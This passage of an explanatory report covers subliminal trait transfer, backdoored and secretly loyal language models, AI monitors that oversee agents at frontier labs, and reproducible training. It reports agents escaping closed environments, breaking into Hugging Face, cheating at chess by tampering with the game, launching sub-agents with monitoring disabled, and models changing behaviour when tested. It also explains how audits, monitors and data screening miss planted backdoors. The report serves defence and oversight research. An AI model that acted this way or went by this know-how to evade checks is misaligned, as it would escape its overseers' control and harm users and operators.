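Suppose a model has only two weights, A and B, and learning to love cats has raised the teacher's A by 2 and its B by 1. When the model continues a list of numbers, each unit of A or B adds 1 to its answer, so the teacher's answer is now 3 higher than the student's. Training closes this gap by adjusting the student's weights in proportion to their effect on the answer, which raises A and B by 1.5 each. If the model's enthusiasm for cats depends on A alone, the teacher's has risen by 2 and the student's by 1.5, even though the student trained only on numbers.

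The general argument is similar. Write d for the teacher's small change in weights, g for the effect of each weight on the answer, and s for the student's adjustment. The gap between their answers is about g · d, and training moves the student by some positive multiple c of that gap, in the direction g:

s = c (g · d) g

s · d = c (g · d)² ≥ 0

The student's adjustment, s, therefore never points away from the teacher's change, d, whatever the training data is about. In the example, d is (2, 1), g is (1, 1) and c is 0.5, so s · d is 4.5.

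This guarantee covers only the change as a whole, so a particular trait may not pass. If enthusiasm for cats had depended on A minus B, the teacher's would have risen by 1 and the student's not at all. A student with a different base model has no guarantee even for the change as a whole, because its answers about numbers and about cats may depend on different weights.

Experiments mostly suggest that traits pass more readily between models with a shared origin. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model from Alibaba. Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, in a study of small models whose history they knew in detail. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When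 the two models had started from different weights and been trained on their data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points. A few of these unrelated pairs had much larger gains, up to 61.1 points.

Developers often train small models on the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next word, instead of on finished text. Tang and colleagues found that a shared base model mattered less with this method, giving students no consistent advantage. Much of the transfer came from the probabilities for animal names, and it fell sharply when the researchers left those out.

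Two models can be related without being identical. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two models from the OLMo family, one for general use and one for step-by-step reasoning, and found signs that the hidden signal in one model's numbers was meaningful to the other. It found no such signs between models from different families, so a model's family matters when choosing a second AI checker.

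### From owls to backdoors

Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged the simplicity of the traits they studied, such as a harmless fondness for owls, as a limitation. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They were concerned about secret loyalties, in which a model has an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Such loyalties are hard to create and measure reliably, so the researchers tested simpler stand-ins.

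In one experiment, a teacher model was trained with a backdoor that made it answer in French when a question included a woman's name and in English otherwise. It answered in French for 95.5% of the questions with women's names. Three student models were then trained on lists of numbers the teacher had generated, which contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of the questions with women's names, with a range of 15.0% to 38.8%, and for none of the other questions.

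In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with the game itself. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for control students.

Skills could also pass from teacher to student. Students trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

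In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which is more information than an ordinary developer would give them by accident. A student trained only on the finished number lists needed 50 times as many of them to acquire the backdoor. Its backdoor rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but they don't claim to know how often it would happen in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

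### A dispute about how robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depended on LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. In their tests, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

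*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) makes a convincing case that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, for every version of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each, the smallest version produced the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the smallest version named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also picked up the preference strongly.

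In these experiments, methods that keep a student close to its base model made transfer stronger, even though they might seem safer. Someone who tests a set of training data and finds no effect can't assume that another developer who trains differently will get the same result.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student usually showed its new preference only if it was given the same opening instructions as in training. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original instructions and 12.9% with none. Feng and colleagues kept the instructions the same throughout, so their results don't contradict this finding. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the effect also varies between models, with meaningful transfer in only one of four when the teacher's preference came from written instructions.

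Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, developed a way to identify a hidden trait from a student model's weights, and it worked for nearly every student they tested. But a preference for an animal is probably much easier to find than a loyalty that somebody has tried to conceal.

### The closer parallel with Thompson

The French backdoor in *Beyond Owls* is closer to Thompson's attack than Roesner and Kohno's agents are, although they took their title from his lecture and their agents resemble self-hosting compilers, with each version building the next. A developer could read every bad instruction in those agents, whereas Thompson's victims had only clean source code to read. A developer who inspected the number lists in *Beyond Owls* would likewise find only numbers, while the backdoor was in the student's weights. The backdoor was also selective,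 so tests without women's names would have missed it.

The main difference is that Thompson's compiler reproduced itself exactly, whereas the students acquired only about a quarter of their teachers' tendency to answer in French. Dubiński and colleagues didn't train further students on the first students' output. If each generation kept the same fraction, the rate of French answers would fall from 23.5% to about 6% in the next generation and 1–2% in the one after.

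## AI auditors and monitors that check other AI systems

The three AI reviewers in Roesner and Kohno's experiment approved a fault that a programmer could have found by reading the instructions. Large AI developers now check their own agents mostly with AI systems, and people see very little of what those agents do.

### Fifty transcripts a week

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company supervises them, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main figures. In this section, a transcript is the record of what an agent did in one session.

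| Stage | Who or what checks | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | An online monitor | Over a billion decisions in August, about one in 47,000 blocked |
| After the action | An offline monitor | About 100,000 transcripts flagged a week |
| Flagged transcripts | Further automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Highest-priority cases | People | About 50 a week |

People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), calculates that this is roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts.

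Most of the transcripts presumably record dull, harmless work, so AI monitors that reliably picked out the worst 50 would make good use of the human readers' time. But the readers see only what the monitors pass on, so they can't find out what the monitors miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the AI summaries that come before human review, or the human review itself.

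OpenAI's earlier figures are similar. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert and were sent to human reviewers. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system. None raised the most serious alert. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every incident employees reported separately, and found others. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't show much about how well the monitor catches faults that are hard to see.

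In October OpenAI described a newer system that puts more AI between the agent and the person. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, adds that for sensitive work another automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert anyone.

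The network records add a valuable check because they don't depend on the agent's transcript. The European Commission's staff discovered the Trivy theft partly from a jump in network traffic, while the scanner's own reports looked normal. OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers label harmless, which helps show what the classifiers miss. People could test the whole chain in the same way by reading a small random sample of unflagged transcripts.

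### Why people hand over the reviewing

Human review became the slowest part of the work as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it in six minutes, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.1, and human review takes up 95% of it. Making the agent even faster would save almost no time, so a company that wants more speed has to spend less time on review. The faster its agents get, the more speed a company gives up by reviewing carefully, and its competitors may choose to review less carefully.

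Having a person make the final decision may also be less of a safeguard than it appears. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they were helping chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents may have influenced fewer choices than that. Still, if a person knows the evidence only through an AI's summary, their approval isn't really a separate check.

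People are also slow compared with agents. In September one of OpenAI's agents found a way to reach the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reviewing 50 a week would need years to work through them. It would take about two years, but that pace is a poor guide to an emergency because 50 is the number of transcripts Anthropic's staff read in a normal week, not the most they could read.

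### Monitors that were not running

DigiNotar's routine test for false certificates was not working when the intruder issued the first ones. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active in the tests where the incident began.

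OpenAI later replayed the agents' behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of this result, and catching a known incident is easier than catching a new one. The September case, which the monitors flagged as it happened, is better evidence that they work.

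The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use unintentionally stopped Anthropic's filter from blocking dangerous biological content. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filter flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had got through. It used another of its own AI checkers, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message that people had sent in the affected period. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.

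A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out some of the relevant records. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases but missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Its staff came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents.

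Both companies have since widened their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its monitoring covers most internal and external settings, including every internal setting in which models use tools. Coverage is still incomplete at both companies, and Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

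### Models that help to test models

Companies also use AI to prepare and run the tests for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents generate test data and environments, then filter and analyse the results. The researchers quote Anthropic's warning, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), that its teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". In the same passage, Anthropic says its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

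OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its closed training systems, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Using strong models for this is sensible because a weaker one might miss a way out that a strong one would later find. But the company learns about a weakness only if the model uses it or reports it. If a model found a way out and did neither, the system would look safer than it was.

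Anthropic has acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could go wrong over several generations of models. A model with a hidden fault could influence the training of its successor and weaken the tests meant to find the fault. They give no case of this happening. Thompson's victims were in a similar position, because they had only the suspect compiler to rebuild the compiler with.

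An attacker could also attack the checker directly. Researchers have shown that tampering with the training of a safety classifier, a model that screens out dangerous requests, can plant a backdoor in it.

### Audits of models with planted faults

A monitor raises no alert for a fault it misses, so researchers measure misses by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

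Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced a blind auditing exercise for language models. Some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams, with different amounts of access, tried to discover them. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors could recover the hidden objectives with tools that break down a model's internal activity into recognisable features, but asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions.

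An audit depends heavily on the auditors' access to the model. In a black-box audit, they can only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer could. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and internal activity, which normally requires the developer's cooperation unless the developer has published the model. Lamerton and Roger cite another experiment in which a simple white-box test detected models with planted backdoors. Nobody yet knows whether it would work on a model trained to defeat such tests.

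Larger models have also passed ordinary safety tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which standard tests failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, from the company's production models. Hacker-Opus appears from its name to be a version of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large commercial models, which would make this a more realistic case than most. Detecting such models is difficult partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

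### A hidden loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested whether black-box audits could find a secret loyalty. They used versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, all small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026. Each behaved like an ordinary assistant unless a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help a particular politician. The model then encouraged the user to take extreme action, such as political violence.

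In all three models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to bring it out. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician, so ordinary use would rarely have exposed it.

The auditors had different amounts of information. The least-informed knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. Others knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and some of these also knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. They used five methods, each with ten written prompts and three answers per prompt. None of these auditors found the loyalty in any model.

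The auditors detected the model's loyalty only when they knew which politician it favoured. The table gives the share of attempts that then succeeded, out of 30 for each method and model.

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
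| Having it continue a text outside the usual chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having it write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These rates are low, but they are per attempt. An auditor who put all 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-weight model would have seen about five revealing answers, whereas the original Qwen models gave none under any of the five methods. Knowing whom to ask about therefore helped more than it would appear from the percentages. However, Lamerton and Roger confirmed each detection by hand and already knew what the loyalty was. An outsider might have dismissed five odd answers as ordinary mistakes.

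Petri, an AI system that audits models by holding conversations with them, held 20 conversations with each model at each level of information. It failed to bring out the planted loyalty when it wasn't told which politician the models were loyal to. When it knew both the politician and the right kind of conversation, the three models showed the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so an auditor who relied on that figure would have accused the wrong model.

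The result was clearer when Lamerton and Roger compared several politicians. They repeated the five methods on the 7-billion-weight model with other politicians' names, giving the auditors the fullest information. Loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of attempts for the model's real favourite and in 4–8% for four others. If a model is merely easy to lead astray, the rates should be similar for all the names.

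An auditor with no particular suspect would need to repeat this comparison many times. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 kinds of conversation, with 20 attempts at each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. She could start with the most likely suspects, but somebody planning a secret loyalty could choose a less obvious trigger.

It is hard to say whether audits of commercial models would do better or worse. Lamerton and Roger used small samples and tried no white-box methods. The loyalty they studied was also crude, since a reader can easily recognise encouragement to violence. A slight preference for one company's products would be much easier to mistake for honest advice.

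### Screening the training data

The researchers had more success when they looked at training data. They prepared three sets in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the examples were planted and the rest were ordinary conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random conversations from each set from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
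|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single planted example is enough to start an investigation. The percentages show how often a top rating was correct, not how many planted examples Claude found. A random 100 conversations from the first set should contain about 12 planted ones, and Claude gave the top rating to five, fewer than half. It also gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations from each set. Two false alarms in a sample of 100 are easy to investigate, but at the same rate a million conversations would produce around 20,000.

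The planted examples were also easy to detect because they openly encouraged extreme acts. A screener would have found nothing objectionable in the number lists of *Beyond Owls*. Lamerton and Roger accept that a more sophisticated attack might evade data screening altogether.

Screening the training data is still probably the best of the methods tested, because it found something without anyone having to know whom the loyalty served. Customers usually can't do this themselves, since commercial developers rarely let them see the training data. The developer has to screen the data or give an outsider access to it.

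### The case for independent tools

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to prioritize this problem. Roger and Pistillo also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement of their findings. It argues that secret loyalties should be easier to study than accidental faults, because each one serves a particular party that auditors can test for.

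The paper mentions a released model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the stated opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner. xAI said it had not intended this. The case shows that a model can defer to its maker's owner without telling users, but it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately made Grok loyal to Musk.

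Kwon and colleagues propose five areas of research. They want researchers to build test models with planted loyalties and try existing defences on them, and to study which attacks are practical, how to protect monitors, and how to find and remove a loyalty after training. They recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers and obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems being evaluated.

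Lamerton and Roger used a model from Anthropic to screen data for models from Alibaba, so the checker and the models came from different developers. When Anthropic has Claude review Claude's transcripts, the checker and the agent are both Claude, so an attacker who had compromised Claude's training might have compromised both.

Developers have reasons to use their own models as checkers. Their own model may be the strongest available to them, and a weaker checker could miss more. They may also be unwilling to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. A checker from another developer can still make correlated errors, failing on the same cases as the model it checks.

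An independent evaluator also needs enough access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The record is mixed. Readers of the fullest outside assessment so far could not see most of the key evidence, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work fell through midway.

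### Relying on the supplier's checker

The owner of the wholesale firm has no transcripts from inside her supplier and no access to its training data. If she uses the checker that comes with her invoice agent, she can reasonably expect it to catch many mistakes that the supplier also wants to prevent, but she has much less reason to expect it to catch the agent favouring the supplier.

The owner can at least check that the AI checker is running. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting known faults to see whether monitors and human reviewers catch them, as American airport security does when it projects images of fake weapons onto its staff's X-ray screens. The owner could add an invoice with the wrong total every week or so. If the checker stopped flagging these invoices, she would know that something was wrong, but a backdoored checker could pass this test indefinitely.

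She has an advantage over Lamerton and Roger's auditors because she has an obvious suspect. Suppose the agent also recommends which goods to buy, and she worries that it favours a company connected to its supplier. She could give it 40 pairs of equally good offers, one from that company and one from a rival, and swap the names and their order at random. An agent with no preference would choose the company about 20 times, and would choose it 30 or more times in only about one in 900 such tests.

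A result like that wouldn't prove a secret loyalty, because the agent might just favour a familiar name. She could check by repeating the test with other well-known companies. A normal result wouldn't clear the agent either, since a loyalty might appear only with very large orders or one particular bank account. In those cases, a payment limit at her bank that neither the agent nor its checker can change would protect her better.

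## Whether an AI checker can be rebuilt and compared

Wheeler could test a compiler because he had readable source code, a repeatable build and an unrelated second compiler. The owner of the wholesale firm might hope that somebody could test the AI that checks her invoices in the same way. The AI's weights correspond to the executable, its training data and procedure roughly to the source code, and the training software and chips to the compiler.

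### Why the same sum can come out differently

Compilation can usually be made to give the same file every time. Models are more awkward because they do most of their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, rounds after every addition, and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

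The exact total is 1,008. In the first line, each 4 is lost to rounding. In the second, the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes adding eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals.

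Thinking Machines found that a model's answers to the same input vary mainly because the number of other customers using the server changes. The server handles several requests at once, and the size of the group affects how it splits long sums among a chip's many small processors. The wholesaler's checker might therefore judge the same invoice differently on a busy afternoon. People often attribute this variation to the processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but that is not the main cause.

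To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set always to choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved repeatable version took 42.

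An invoice checker could easily tolerate that delay. An auditor with the same weights, software and type of chip could then rerun an old check and confirm that the supplier had used the model it claimed. But the rerun would not show how the model got its weights, and a backdoored checker would approve the attacker's invoice every time.

### Repeating a training run

An auditor has to repeat the training to check where the weights came from. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a single rounding difference can affect every later step.

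Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. They calculated with more digits than they needed and then rounded, which removes most small differences between chips. Rounding fails when a value is close to a boundary. For example, 0.12349 rounds to 0.123, but 0.12351 rounds to 0.124. The trainer therefore shares some of its rounding decisions so the auditor can round the same way. The method worked on an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

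*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a larger language model whose whole main training run can be repeated bit for bit. Its developers published the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, so anyone can rerun part of the training on an ordinary computer. The reruns work on processors from several makers. This gives some of the protection of Wheeler's second compiler, since a fault in one maker's chips should produce results that don't match those from another's. However, the arithmetic on all of these processors is done by the developers' proprietary library, and if every auditor uses it, a backdoor in it could affect all the reruns equally. The repeatable version of matrix multiplication, the central calculation, is also several times slower than the standard one.

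The saved copies let an auditor check a sample instead of the whole run. In an invented example, a run of 100,000 steps has 1,000 stretches between saved copies. An auditor who replays ten stretches at random has about a 40% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 50 of them, but only a 1% chance if the trainer cheated in one. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and reports little extra work for the trainer on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

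*ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for companies that pay someone else to adapt a model, requires the rebuilt model to match the original bit for bit. Accepting a close match would be easier, but a dishonest trainer could then make many changes that each fall within the tolerance and add up to a large one. In tests, the rebuilt model matched exactly only when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the trainer.

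This work shows that exact rebuilding is possible, but no one has yet shown it at the scale of leading commercial models, which have far more than 2 billion weights. A full rebuild of such a model would cost at least as much as the original training, and its developer would have to give the auditor the training data.

### Training data as the counterpart of source code

Even an exact rebuild would prove less about a model than about a compiler. Source code specifies what a program does in each case, so a reviewer can look for the instruction that treats the login program differently. Training data consists of examples, and the effect of each depends on the others and on the training procedure. No rule determines how a model trained on a million invoices should judge the next one.

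This also rules out a direct copy of Wheeler's test, which relied on source code to define what every version of the parent compiler had to do. If the wholesaler's auditor trained a model of a different design on the same data, it would have different weights and sometimes give different verdicts, even if everybody had been honest. She could not tell from those differences whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

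Rebuilding a model exactly from poisoned data reproduces the poison, just as rebuilding xz from its infected bundle reproduced the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. The paper also cites an Anthropic finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights.

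Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to turn up so few documents. If 250 were scattered among 100 million, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a one in 40 chance of seeing even one. If she did see one, she might not recognise it, since the number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments looked harmless.

Most AI checkers also start from a base model, which plays the same role as Wheeler's parent compiler. An auditor who repeats only the later training will get a perfect match even if the base model was already compromised.

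Retraining an AI checker on clean data may not remove a backdoor either, because the backdoor can be in the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers discarded an image model's weights and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. People can read the code that defines the architecture, but only 37% of professional reviewers in the same research noticed an added component. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the compiler that prepares a finished model for a particular chip, which is very close to Thompson's attack.

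A rebuild is still useful evidence because a match shows that nobody altered the weights after training, much as an independent build of Orion could have exposed the file swapped at SolarWinds. A match also ties the supplier to a particular dataset, which investigators can return to if something goes wrong. But someone has to judge the data, which nobody can yet do as confidently as a programmer can judge a few thousand lines of code.

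### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An auditor can search a model's finished weights for a backdoor instead of its training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no feasible search would find one, given certain assumptions from cryptography.

They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Let h be an honestly trained model and h* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

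|Pr[D(h*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"]|

is negligible. In other words, the test is practically no more likely to raise an alarm about a backdoored model than about a clean one. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows too fast as the models get larger.

The first of the theorem's two parts applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, when auditors can only send it inputs and see its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor so that these auditors cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs would not help the auditors make new ones.

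The second part applies even to auditors who have the weights and all the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that no efficient procedure can solve certain mathematical problems. For one kind of model the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other it is finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. Specialists generally believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

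This second result is a particularly serious problem for rebuilding, because the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that set the model's starting point. An auditor who repeats the training with the recorded random numbers will get the same backdoored model, bit for bit. If she uses her own, she will get a different model, but the difference won't be evidence of tampering.

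Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would also have to prove that it trained the model correctly, which currently takes much more computing than the training itself. This could protect a bank that only rents computing power, but it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the trainer to choose the data and method, as nearly every buyer of an AI checker does.

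If the assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general test that works on every model. It doesn't prove that an AI checker can contain a backdoor that no examination of its weights can detect, because nobody has shown that the second part extends to large language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for attackers who can influence the model only through the labels (the attached answers) of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the attacker's trigger from those labels, an investigator with as many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise it too. If the rule for the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

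The argument is sound, but an investigator rarely has those examples before an attack. Kaneko also distinguishes working out a trigger from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the result covers only working out the trigger. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights has other ways to plant a backdoor.

### When two checkers miss the same invoices

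If nobody can rebuild the wholesaler's checker, she could buy a second one from another developer and investigate whenever the two disagree. She would be comparing verdicts instead of files, so two uncompromised checkers will sometimes disagree. They will also sometimes make the same mistake.

Suppose each checker misses a share p of bad invoices, and the correlation between their misses is r, which is 0 if they miss invoices independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share that both miss is:

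p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss an invoice if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance, which is the added chance that both miss it because their errors are related. If each checker misses 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Bad invoices that both miss | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
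| 1 | 10% | 100 |

A buyer who assumes independence will expect ten misses, but a correlation of 0.5 will produce 55. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains that some correlation is normal even between separate teams, because some cases are hard for everyone. Wheeler could set Knight and Leveson's experiment aside, but it applies directly to an invoice checker, which must handle thousands of different inputs.

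### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are not values of r, so they can't be used in the formula. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

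A different brand name is therefore weak evidence of a different origin. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to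 each other's.

Those studies used older models and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

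The paper also converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation r, the number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By this measure, the votes of the three leading models contained as much statistical evidence as those of about 1.4 independent judges, and the votes of a panel of ten judges built from five small open models contained as much as those of about 3.5. This doesn't mean that four judges could replace the ten.

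Other recent measurements vary. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.43 between models from six developers on 41 questions, or 0.21 under a different scoring method. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. No single value of r suits every task, so a buyer should measure it on documents like her own rather than assume it is close to zero.

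### Why a weaker second checker may be better

The errors of the leading models and the small open models in the study by Hossain and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.07. This makes a weak model surprisingly useful as a second checker. When two checkers have different error rates, p and q, both are wrong on this share of cases:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

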